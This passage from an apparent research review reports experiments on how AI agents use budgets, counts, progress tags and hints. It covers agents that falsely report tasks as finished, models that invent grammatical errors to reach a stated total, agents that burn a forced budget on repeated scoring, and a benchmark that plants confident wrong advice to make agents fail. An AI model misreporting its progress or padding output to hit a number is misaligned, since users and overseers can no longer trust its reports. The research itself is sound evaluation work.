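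The clearest reversal in the experiment comes from comparing this model with its reasoning mode on and off. Over four of the schedules, turning reasoning on raised success by 7.6 points (interval 3.8 to 11.2) when the prompt had no cue, but lowered it by 5.1 points (interval 1.8 to 8.3) when the prompt stated the budget. An evaluator's advice on whether to use reasoning would therefore depend on which of these prompts they had tested.

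Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the reasoning version took the invitation to answer from memory and stopped too soon. When the tool failed twice and then recovered, the reasoning version answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions with no cue and on 77% with the budget. The version without reasoning did so on 11% with the budget. But the budget condition includes both the invitation and the counter, and Zhang and colleagues did not run the reasoning version with the invitation alone, so the counter may not be the cause.

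There is little evidence on stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was shown a counter only together with a price for each call. With both, its success on 200 questions rose from 51.8% to 66.3%, though a few points of the gain may come from repairs to the answer format that the earlier run lacked. It answered nearly every dead-source question, typically on the seventh action, and the timing hardly depended on how long the source had been failing. Claude Sonnet 5, without any cue, answered 69 out of 100 dead-source questions and was the only unaided model whose stopping depended partly on the evidence. Zhang and colleagues never showed it a counter. A model that already stops at the right time might gain less from one, but that is a guess.

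The same caution applies to showing a model how many tokens it has left before its context (the text it can take in at once) fills up. The model might well hurry as it nears the limit, or wait for the limit as the small models did. None of these conditions included such a count, and a limit of eight actions is a poor stand-in for a limit of many thousands of tokens.

### A wrong budget in a simulated laboratory

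Another experiment included a budget that was accidentally wrong. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had agents run a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. Only 7% of the candidates worked, and the laboratory rejected orders for the rest. Each agent had 15 rounds of four measurements. The measurements had random error, so a high reading could come from a good candidate or from luck. The agent therefore had to divide its 60 measurements between testing new candidates and retesting old ones. At the end, the agent nominated one candidate and received that candidate's true value as its score.

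Most of the five models repeated measurements far too often. A simple scripted rule did best when 24% of its measurements were repeats. The share was 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, 91% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few, at 14%. All five models made a worse final pick than the scripted rule.

Karim and Keon later found two flaws in their prompts. The message that followed a rejected order gave the budget as one order per round instead of four. The ordering prompts also omitted that the score would be the true value of the final pick. They corrected both, and the budget line became "15 rounds, 4 orders per round, 60 measurements in total". They then reran Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 under two versions of the prompt, reusing the seeds (the settings that fix the random errors and failures) from 60 of the original campaigns.

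The corrections made little difference. In five of the six comparisons, the share of repeats moved by less than 1.1 points, about as much as when Karim and Keon reran the uncorrected prompts on the same day. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose share fell by 4.6 points under the prompt that said nothing about measurement error. Under the other prompt, its share barely changed, but its final picks got worse. Those shifts are too large to be run-to-run variation, so the new wording caused them, but the two corrections were made together and the results don't show which one mattered.

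A misstated budget probably does more harm when the agent decides for itself when to finish. In the experiment with failing searches, a new limit moved the small models' answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The laboratory agents responded only weakly to a fourfold error in the budget, but they could not miss a deadline, because the harness ran every campaign to the end and then asked for a nomination. Each round also still called for four orders, regardless of the follow-up message.

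When rejected orders were also not counted, so that a bad guess could never use up a measurement, Gemini's share of repeats fell by 6 to 11 percentage points from the original. The other two models' shares barely changed. In every case, at least 74.8% of measurements were still repeats.

### When the agent isn't short of a summary

Karim and Keon also tried a running summary close to the one GPT-4 had needed in the bandit task. It listed each candidate measured so far, with the number of readings, their average and their likely error. The summary changed Gemini's share of repeated measurements by less than a point and raised DeepSeek's by 0.8 points and Opus's by 4.4, though it should have lowered them if agents repeat measurements because they lose track of them.

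A list of ten untried candidates worked much better. It lowered the share of repeats by 18 points for Opus, 26 for Gemini and 31 for DeepSeek. These agents repeated old measurements mainly because they had run short of new names worth trying. A summary of what they had already done could hardly supply that, while the list could. An agent in a building may be in the same position: told that it has found three objects out of five, it still has to think of somewhere else to look. (The list held suggestions drawn from the agent's own readings, not a count of what existed, so this is an analogy.)

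In the same experiment, the models' ranking also depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't mention measurement error, DeepSeek V3.1 made the best final picks of the three models in the prompt tests, averaging 7.78 on a scale where the best candidate scores 8.76. When the prompt stated the size of the error, DeepSeek fell to last at 7.63 and Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 7.85.

At least one such effect did not replicate. Karim and Keon found that telling DeepSeek how to choose its final pick raised the value of that pick by 0.07, and the result survived their correction for testing several models and prompts. When they repeated the comparison on 120 new seeds, the gain shrank to 0.008, with an interval that comfortably included zero. The score with the advice was the same as before, but the score without it was higher, apparently because it had been low by chance the first time.

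### Telling agents what stage they have reached

In these experiments the agents got accurate figures and often failed to act on them. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested something simpler, whether an agent can say how far along it is. It measured the accuracy of progress reports, so its results bear on exploration and stopping only by analogy. Agents worked through 12 scripted scheduling and customer-support scenarios and had to end certain replies with a tag for the current stage: waiting for information, ready to act, partly done or finished.

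Six of the seven models reported less reliably before the end than at the end, by margins of 29 to 89 points. For example, Qwen3.5-35B gave the correct tag at 98% of finished checkpoints but at no more than 22% of checkpoints at any earlier stage. All seven models, including GPT-5.5, date from 2026 or shortly before.

In one version, the harness gave the model the true stage in a line beginning "Current task stage". In another, the tag was a fixed word, so the model had nothing to work out. Neither version generally closed the gap. For the six models with a clear gap, the true-stage line accounts for at most a sixth of it, even on the most favorable reading of the intervals. This is fairly clearly because models seldom named the wrong stage. They mostly left the tag out or called another tool when they should have reported, so giving them the correct value couldn't help much. A reminder placed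 just before the reply did somewhat better, but its largest gain was 9.3 points.

In live customer-service conversations, the stages that agents reported were often wrong. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at more than 90% of checkpoints before they acted, but at only 6% and 12% in the middle of a task. Their wrong reports usually named a stage that the task had already left. After Wang and colleagues removed the formatting that GPT-6 Astra put around its tags, that model was right at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48% of those after completion, because it kept reporting finished work as unfinished. A harness that builds a progress count from the agent's own reports could therefore feed errors back into the prompt, and those errors would differ between models. Taking the count from the environment avoids this.

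Whether a model reports a task as finished also depends on who is supposed to do the rest. Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent still needed and told it that another system would handle the remaining step. False claims of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models, although the same work remained.

Asking for progress reports can itself reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Wang and colleagues tested eight models in two setups. One required the stage tags and stopped the run when a tag marked the task complete or when the tags were missing. The other asked for no tags and stopped when the agent replied without calling a tool. The completion rate was 13 percentage points lower in the setup with tags, with an interval from 7 to 19. Missing tags ended 23% of its runs, while tags that wrongly marked the task complete ended fewer than 2%. The setups also differed in their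 instructions, so the 13-point difference reflects the combined effect of the instructions and the stopping rules.

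## Experiments that tell agents how many items exist or are wanted

An agent that knows the total can tell when its search is incomplete, which a running count alone can't show, but it still has to act on that knowledge. In the most tightly controlled test of a stated number, the model doesn't have to search because it sees the whole text at once.

### A stated number of errors

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages from essays by people learning English. An annotator had marked three to seven grammatical errors in each four-sentence passage. The models had to describe each error and then state how many they had found. One prompt asked whether the text contained errors, and another told the model that the text contained errors. The other three gave an exact number of errors, which was correct in one prompt, two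 too high in another and two too low in the third.

The table shows how far the average report was above or below the annotator's count:

| Model | "Contains errors" | Correct total | Total too high | Total too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
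| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The GPT and Claude models mostly reported as many errors as the prompt stated, whether or not that number was correct. When it was two too high, they matched it exactly in 93–100% of replies, while the Gemini models never did. The Gemini models reported too few errors under every prompt, so it is unclear from this experiment whether they resist stated totals or are just reluctant to report errors.

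Telling the models only that errors existed, rather than asking whether there were any, changed each model's average by less than one error. So the stated number seems to act as a quota, and the effect doesn't come from assurance that errors exist. In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. Told that there were six, it repeated that one and added five invalid ones, four of them about nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Yang doesn't try to settle whether the models were imitating the prompt, obeying it or anchoring on the number as people do. But they did more than copy the number into the last line of the reply, since over the whole experiment they described 18,182 errors, almost exactly the sum of the totals they gave.

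### How many of the extra finds are real

Yang scored the descriptions with a measure called F<sub>0.5</sub>, which combines recall (the share of real errors found) with precision (the share of reports that are right) and gives more weight to precision. It doesn't show directly whether a higher total produces more real finds or more false ones, but the formula makes it possible to work this out. If E is the number of marked errors, R the number reported and T the number of reports that match a marked error, then

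F<sub>0.5</sub> = 1.25 T / (R + 0.25 E)

Yang's results supply everything except T. Solving for it gives these averages per passage, where E is 4.9:

| Model | Reported: low total → high total | Matching a marked error | Not matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.2 → 6.9 | 1.5 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 2.6 → 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 → 6.9 | 1.8 → 2.7 | 1.5 → 4.2 |
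| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 → 6.8 | 2.0 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 3.8 |

Recall and false positives both rise with the stated total, but false positives rise much more. Roughly one in four of the Claude models' extra reports was a real error, compared with almost none of GPT-5.4's. These figures are rough because the scoring program accepts any report whose quoted words overlap a marked error and counts a report as false if it can't find the quoted words in the passage, which hurt GPT-5.4's results most. Some "false" reports may also be real errors that the annotator let pass.

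Telling agents the correct total mostly shortened lists that were too long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 4.9 errors when given the total, compared with 7.6 when told only that errors existed. By the same calculation, the number of real errors it found rose from 2.1 to 2.5. GPT-5.4 cut its list from 12.8 to 5.1 but seems to have dropped real errors along with false ones, with the number of real errors falling from 2.3 to 1.0.

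Yang's count score rewards reporting the right number of errors, regardless of where they are. When the prompt says that the text contains errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.71 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.56. When the prompt gives the correct total, GPT-5.4 scores 0.99 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.70, because the prompt has supplied the answer and only GPT-5.4 uses it. GPT-5.4's F<sub>0.5</sub> barely moves from 0.2, which an evaluator who scored only the number of errors would have missed.

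Yang also had the models rewrite 83 of the passages so that a program could compare their edits with those of two annotators. Giving the models the correct total instead of no number raised the count score by 0.22 on average and the edit score by 0.04.

This is direct evidence about stated totals, including false ones, and that a prompt's effect depends on the model. It applies to exploration only by analogy. A model looking for a sixth error can reread four sentences or make something up, whereas an agent in a building can't pick up an object that doesn't exist. But an agent that reports its findings in a list could also make up entries.

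### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Code review would be the natural next place to test the effect of telling an agent the total, since reviewers often have to list every flaw in a file. A short literature search found no experiment that tells a model how many bugs or vulnerabilities a program contains and measures the effect, though one may exist. Two related experiments show what such a test might find.

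*Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could identify all the vulnerabilities in long code files, into which a model had written one, three, five or nine types. In files written in C, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when there was one, 62% when there were three and 46% when there were nine, with almost no false reports. This suggests that models have room to improve, and a model that has listed four flaws has a reason to look again if it is told there are nine. But the decline didn't appear in Python, where the same model's recall rose from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine. Pushkar and colleagues interpret the general pattern as models giving up after a few finds, but the model that planted the flaws may instead have done so less successfully when it had to fit nine into one file. All five tested models are now old.

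Telling a model how many flaws exist could help it find more of them or only make it report more. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a less specific claim, that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" or "SAFE", meaning that it contained at least one flaw or none. Eight models reviewed 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. On average, recall was 14.6 percentage points higher with the "VULNERABLE" label than with the "SAFE" label, and the false positive rate was 14.0 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 points more of the vulnerable code and 32 points more of the harmless code, while GPT-5.2 flagged about 10 points less of each. The label changed how readily models flagged code but hardly improved their ability to distinguish vulnerable code from harmless code.

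### A count of records that the agent hasn't opened

In the reservation test, an agent does have to take a step to find the second item. Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the one to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. They gave each agent a search tool, a tool for opening a record and a tool for one irreversible action. The table shows how often agents took that action without first asking the user:

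| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with "total_matches: 2" | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

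An exact count helped the newest models more than a warning that other records might match. The warning stopped them almost as often when there was only one record as when there were more, because they couldn't find out whether others existed. When told the count was two, they could check, and they then asked which reservation the user meant.

The earlier agents acted in 54% of runs, even though they generally understood the count. Most could correctly say how many reservations matched when asked separately, and many mentioned the count in their reasoning but cancelled the first reservation anyway. They opened the second record in only 30% of runs, although doing so took just one more search. They went on to act in 8% of the runs in which they had opened it and in 74% of the others. Cautious agents may be more likely both to open the record and to hold back, so this comparison doesn't prove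 that opening it stopped them. But when Zhao and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on the same request, the difference was still 48 percentage points on average.

The agent learns from the count that another reservation exists, but not its number, date or route. It needs a reservation number to cancel a flight and already has one, so it can finish the job as it understands it without using the count. A list is harder to ignore because the agent then has two numbers and must choose between them. Zhao and colleagues explain this using the linguistic idea that "the reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes there is only one, an assumption that is hard to maintain after seeing two candidates.

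Agents did respond to a count in a second set of tasks, where a user asked them to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record gave an item count of 1. Among the 27 agents that reliably deleted folders that really were empty, the deletion rate was 28% when the record gave the count and 29% when it listed the contents. When the user hadn't claimed that the folder was empty, the rates were 67% and 69%. The agents seem to have checked the user's claim against the record they were about to delete, but not to have looked for a record they couldn't see. The two sets of tasks differ in several other ways, so this is only the most likely explanation.

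Zhao and colleagues also tested a false total. The user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", but the search result still listed two. The 18 agents that reliably acted when there was one record acted in 78% of runs with the false total, up from 65% without it. Across all 31 agents tested, the rise was 7 percentage points and could be due to chance. Without the false total, GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 79% of runs and acted in 9%. With it, GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 5% and acted in 95%. The newest Claude and GPT models still read both records and never acted. If other agents trust a user's total as GLM-4.7 did, a total that is too low will end their search even when the environment shows a higher one.

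### More reasoning, or a firmer instruction

The same model can respond to a count quite differently depending on how long it reasons. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At medium effort, it opened the record in 79% and acted in 14%, and at high effort, it opened the record in 95% and acted in 3%. It still acted in at least 96% of runs when only one record matched, so higher effort did not simply make it less likely to act. Evaluators who test the effect of a disclosed count at different effort settings might therefore reach opposite conclusions.

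Adding one line to the prompt cut the rate at which the 36 earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. With this line, agents were instructed to act only within what the user's words authorize and, if a description fits more than one record, to report this and ask. The agents mostly stopped acting and hardly checked more often, opening the second record in 32% of runs, compared with 30% before. They also acted less when the search showed a single matching record and nothing was in doubt, with the average rate falling from 80% to about 45%.

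Agents responded to the line in two ways, which the averages don't show. Seven agents used it as a check, holding back when there were two records and going ahead when there was one. Llama 4 Maverick, which had never opened a second record, began to do so in 65% of runs. The line made 16 other agents less likely to act at all, and they did so in no more than a quarter of runs even when only one record existed. Both groups would get excellent scores on a test containing only ambiguous requests.

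### When the tool leaves the count out

The newest models' perfect record depended on the tool's output indicating that there was something to find. To test agents without that signal, Zhao and colleagues changed tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its search by name and zip code returns only the first matching customer, and in the original data no two customers share both. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as an existing one.

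When this other customer came first in the database, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations. They completed the task in 10%, compared with 65% when there was only one customer. When the other customer came second, nothing went wrong. The two newest models tested also changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations. A benchmark score for these agents depends on the order of customers in the database and on a count the tool doesn't return.

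This kind of tool is common in evaluations. Zhao and colleagues examined 418 search tools. All 82 benchmark tools that limited their results gave no sign that more existed, compared with 40% of the tools in general use that limited theirs. The researchers chose the tools by hand, so these shares may not hold more widely.

### Tasks that ask for a fixed number

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PushBench, a longer test than a reservation task, which takes only a few steps, and one in which an agent has to keep going until it has collected between 10 and 100 items. The items are files and other artifacts from three real software projects, and each must meet some condition, such as being a test or containing a certain keyword. The agent submits the identifiers of what it finds, and a program called the verifier accepts or rejects each one. The *verified count* is the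 number of different valid items submitted so far, so duplicates add nothing.

The run succeeds only if the verified count reaches the target within a fixed number of steps. Cai and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can give up before reaching the target. In *false completion*, the agent ends the run claiming to have finished. They use *premature stopping* more narrowly than usual, for cases where the agent ends the run without that claim or by asking the user what to do.

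They compared three controllers, a controller being the part of the harness that carries out the agent's actions and reports the results. Each model ran both in a simple loop and in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. There were 36 tasks, nine at each of four targets:

| Model and loop | Standard | Gated | State-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, simple | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LangGraph | 8% | 3% | 72% |
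| GPT-4.1, simple | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, LangGraph | 31% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, simple | 31% | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, LangGraph | 17% | 22% | 78% |

The gap between models depends on the controller. In the simple loop, GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4.1 mini by 28 points under the standard controller and ties with it under state tracking. In LangGraph, GPT-4.1 leads GPT-5.4 by 14 points under the standard controller and trails it by 6 points under state tracking.

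It would be easy to take the last column as proof that agents do better when they can see how many items remain. All the agents had a target, so the experiment doesn't compare a stated total with silence. The controllers differed in how they handled progress. Under the standard one, an agent had to keep track for itself of which items it had submitted and which the verifier had accepted. The gated controller left that job to the agent too, but refused to end the run below the target. The state-tracking controller showed the agent its progress at every step, and if it tried to stop early, told it that it hadn't reached the target. (Cai and colleagues list verified and remaining counts among the feedback available to controllers, but their paper doesn't print the messages, so the standard agents may also have seen some figures after a submission.)

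The state-tracking controller also handled much of the task itself. It removed duplicates before submission, turned repeated searches into requests for the next unseen page, replaced empty submissions with new searches and blocked early endings. Cai and colleagues added some of these functions one at a time for GPT-4.1 in LangGraph. Filtering duplicates did not raise success above the gated controller's 39%. Remembering which pages the agent had seen raised it to 44%, with or without duplicate filtering. Adding a buffer, from which the controller could submit documents found in earlier searches, raised it to 72%. No version showed the count alone, so the gain can't be attributed to the count.

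A second set of tasks asked for 3 to 20 small jobs, such as checking a data file or repairing a file's description. In both loops, all three models failed every task under the standard and gated controllers, but succeeded in 25–50% of tasks with a controller that tracked the jobs and steered the models to the next one. Cai and colleagues treat these failures as evidence about persistence, but GPT-5.4 had no jobs accepted under either of the first two controllers. It therefore had some problem other than losing count, and telling it how many jobs remained would probably have helped little.

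Stronger models can also do some of the tracking themselves. When Cai and colleagues gave agents a general memory for notes but kept the standard controller, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72% of the collection tasks, about as often as with state tracking, while GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on at most 6%. On the small jobs, adding the memory raised GPT-5.4's accepted jobs from none to about seven per task, with a success rate of 42–46%. GPT-5.4 could therefore do the work, but without the memory it may have been losing track of the steps within each job.

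Finally, Cai and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4. The agents could query the verifier for their status at any time, and the prompt included an instruction to continue until they reached the target. Each succeeded on seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 and on three of nine with a target of 100. A longer prompt added an instruction to keep a checklist of accepted items, rejected items, searches made and the number remaining. Neither agent's success rates changed with the longer prompt, though nine tasks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the checklist. Both agents usually fell short of 100 even though they were given the total and could look up their progress.

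### An attainable score and a compulsory budget

An open-ended task may have no total to disclose, but evaluators can still tell the agent in the prompt how much better it could do. In one experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve the instructions for a model that wrote poems. A judge with hidden preferences scored the poems, and the agent could request a limited number of these scores while it worked.

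In one condition, the prompt told the agent that near-perfect instructions existed, that they would average about 9 on the judge's scale, and that a score around 4 was far from the best possible. With a budget of 1,000 scores, this addition alone raised GPT-5.5's final result from 0.13 to 0.41 on a normalized scale. It also helped Opus, but less. A longer prompt that added general advice about searching didn't make Opus request more scores, but Opus got better results from those it requested and, with a budget of 10,000, used about 1.3 times as many tokens. This looks like an effect of assurance, since the agent learned that the task was worth more thought. But the prompt also gave the agent a target score, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

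In another condition, the harness rejected final answers and told the agent that the final evaluation would unlock once it had used 95% of its budget. The agents used nearly all of it, largely by rescoring instructions they had already tried, in very large batches. Their final results were worse than those of agents whose harness regularly cleared or condensed their working notes. Like GPT-4o with its six grammatical errors, they met the number without doing the work it was supposed to measure. Agents that were only told to work harder each time they submitted an answer tended to stop early instead. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually declared that it had nothing left to try, with more than half the budget unused on average.

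## Experiments on how hints become instructions

An evaluator revising a prompt could replace the hint "2 remain" with the directive "find the remaining 2" without considering it a change, because both give the same number. An agent can also respond to the hint as though it were the directive. In either case, a score that seems to measure how the agent uses information will partly measure how it follows instructions.

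The closest experiments gave agents a record of finished steps, a user's theory about a bug, or a file containing the answer. None used counts, so they apply to totals and progress counts only by analogy. Their results seem contradictory at first, because agents often failed to act on facts available to them but followed wrong suggestions that they could have checked.

### The same record at four strengths

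*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a procurement experiment that kept the task's rules fixed and varied how forcefully the harness used the record of what was done. In the ten-step version, a scripted user sent 44 messages, asked for the steps out of order, cancelled one and changed what some others depended on. The agent had to carry out each step once and refuse steps that were cancelled or depended on unfinished work. To carry out a step, it wrote a booking line with the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message. A program checked these lines, and a single mistake failed the whole project.

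In the weakest condition, the agent had only the transcript. In the next, the harness attached an accurate checklist to every user message. In the directive condition, software identified the step the user meant and added a line such as "step s10 is already DONE. Do not redo it". The strongest condition, enforcement, kept the directives and rejected any booking that broke the rules.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, lenient scoring | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
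|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 79% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 90% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The enforcement row reveals little about the models because the gate rejects their mistakes. A program that simply books every request would score 99% behind the same gate.

The first column also overstates the gap between displayed facts and orders. Agents sometimes quoted the new work-order number while declining to do the work, and the strict program counted this as a booking. Under the lenient scoring, which doesn't count it, the lead of directives over the checklist shrinks from 29 points to 11, which could be chance once Zhang and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons. On larger projects with 15 steps and more dependencies, the lenient lead was 15 points and remained significant after the correction.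 So orders probably work better than displayed facts for this model, but by less than the strict scores suggest.

The gap between the two models also depends on the condition. Under strict scoring, the larger model leads by 13 points with the transcript and 23 with the checklist, but the two tie with enforcement.

### A step that was already done

One agent rebooked a step even though it had read a checklist showing that the step was finished. The step was to obtain a delivery insurance certificate, and the agent had already booked it under work order 1941. Five messages later, the user mentioned the step again with a new work-order number but didn't ask the agent to redo anything. The agent's instructions said that each step happens once, and that if the user mentions a finished step again, the agent should confirm that it is done.

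Qwen3-235B booked the step again when it had only the transcript. It did the same when it had the checklist, writing that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed". When it had the directive, it pointed the user to work order 1941 instead of booking the step again.

To find out what made the difference, Zhang and colleagues collected 248 of these moments from transcript-only runs. They kept the conversation up to that point fixed, changed one thing, and had the model reply eight times. The table gives the share of replies that booked the finished step again. (The system prompt is the block of standing instructions that comes before a conversation.)

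| Added to the request | In the user's message | In the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | |
| Full checklist | 10% | 21% |
| Only the line marking this step DONE | 10% | |
| Directive: already DONE, do not redo | 1% | 9% |

The comparison between the DONE line and the directive is the closest one here to comparing "2 remain" with "find the remaining 2". Both name the step, give its status, and appear in the user's message. The directive's order not to redo the step cut repeats from 10% to 1%. But the directive also told the agent to refer to the earlier booking instead, so the two messages differed in more than grammatical mood.

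When the agent acted by calling real tools, the DONE line worked nearly as well as the directive. The agent repeated finished steps 9% of the time with nothing added, 1% with the DONE line and 0% with the directive. Part of the directive's advantage may therefore come from the text version's artificial booking line. The smaller model's results support this. It repeated finished steps 47% of the time in the text version, often right after stating that it would not book anything, but only 2% of the time with tools.

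When the larger model did repeat a step, it had usually overlooked the record of the step's completion rather than considered and overruled it. In 42 of 52 cases, its reply never mentioned that the step was done. It confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead. The record was available, but nothing in the agent's routine required it to check whether the step was already done.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the software identifying the step for the agent. They added a line to the checklist that named the step but gave no instruction. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 52% to 34%. On the larger projects it barely changed, while Qwen3.6-35B's rose from 27% to 51%. Naming the step was no substitute for the directive. Qwen3-235B may have done worse on ten-step projects because it treated the hint as an instruction to carry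 out the named step, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### What reasoning changes

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-235B succeeded on 80% of ten-step projects from the transcript alone, and the checklist did not improve that rate. On the larger projects, the checklist still raised success from 63% to 88%. Going from the checklist to directives raised success by another 7 or 8 points in both cases, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that reasons through each message seems to work out most of what a directive would have told it.

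It could do this only when the prompt stated the rule that each step happens once. With only the transcript and an earlier version of the instructions that omitted this rule, Qwen3-235B succeeded on 27% of projects without reasoning and 29% with it. Adding the rule raised these figures to 38% and 80%. (Zhang and colleagues also changed the order of the user's requests between versions, but this accounted for only 3 points without reasoning, the only condition where they measured it.) For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, adding the rule raised the number of successes from 16 to 32 out of 32 projects with reasoning, and from 4 to 11 without it.

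An evaluator who tested Qwen3-235B only with the shorter instructions would have concluded that reasoning didn't help with this task, but with one more sentence in the instructions, reasoning raised the model's score by 42 points.

### Obeying a directive that is wrong

Directives helped because agents obeyed them, but agents also obeyed wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues had another model rephrase the user's requests. The software that matched requests to steps then made mistakes on about 2% of them, and wrongly reported steps to the agent as done. The success rate with directives dropped from 92% to 58% on the same 64 projects, because a single wrong directive could ruin a project. The success rate with the checklist barely changed, from 62% to 61%.

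On PM-Bench, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues ran next, the conditions ranked in the opposite order. The agent goes through a simulated week in 80 steps and has to carry out 81 planned tasks when they fall due. For some tasks, the text of the step signals that the task is due, but for others the agent has to check a clock or query another source. The directive software therefore had to judge what was due, and for Qwen3-235B only 72% of the software's announcements were right.

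| Condition | Score, Qwen3-235B | Wrong picks when nothing or something else was due | Clock and source checks | Score, Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 8 | 28 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 1 | 29 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 16 | 62 | 0.72 |
| Gate that blocks tasks not judged due | 0.70 | 14 | 46 | 0.55 |
| Gate that blocks only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 9 | 65 | 0.66 |

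(The score combines how many due tasks the agent picked with how many of its picks were right. The two columns in the middle are for Qwen3-235B, per run.)

Showing the agent the record worked at least as well as any stronger intervention. The checklist almost eliminated Qwen3-235B's wrong picks, because the agent could see what each task was waiting for and stopped acting when nothing was due. When given directives, it mostly picked what the software announced, whether that was right or wrong.

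The column of checks matters most for exploration. The agent was told in the checklist that some tasks depended on the time, but it looked at the clock no more often than before. The directive software also alerted the agent when it hadn't looked, and checks roughly doubled. The agent missed 25% of tasks with this software, compared with 34% under the checklist. So the record improved decisions about what the agent could already see, while the prompting made it check the clock. These are averages over four runs of the same simulated week, and the number of checks varied a lot from run to run.

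In an airline customer-service benchmark, showing the model how the airline's rules applied to each booking was again about as effective as blocking forbidden changes. Qwen3-235B passed 39% of trials with the ordinary tools, 52% when the harness displayed this information, and 54% when the harness blocked forbidden changes. Blocking made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which seldom attempted a forbidden change.

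### Wrong advice that begins "I think"

A prompt can also contain something that the agent should ignore. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added wrong advice to the tasks of six existing benchmarks without changing the environments or graders. The name refers to the "XY problem", in which people ask about their attempted solution, X, instead of the problem they need help with, Y.

A typical addition was "I think you need to update sshd_config", in a task where changing that file would not help. In most of the benchmarks, a model that had seen the correct answer wrote the advice, with instructions to make it plausible but cause any agent that followed it to fail. The advice had to begin with "I think" but could not contain words like "maybe" or "probably", so it was phrased as a hint but sounded confident.

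| Score in %, without → with the advice | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 91.4 → 67.2 | 85.6 → 53.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 79.8 → 71.4 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 77.2 → 68.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer software tasks) | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 53.8 → 37.2 |
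| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 67.4 → 36.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 | 51.8 → 48.5 | 43.6 → 38.5 | 46.8 → 41.5 |
| MCP-Atlas (research with many tools) | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 | 66.9 → 55.0 | 83.0 → 68.1 | 79.6 → 58.8 |

Scores fell in 29 of the 30 cells. The customer-service row is the weakest evidence about hints, because the simulated customer proposes the wrong action and confirms it if the agent agrees. An agent that then cancels the order has arguably done what the customer asked.

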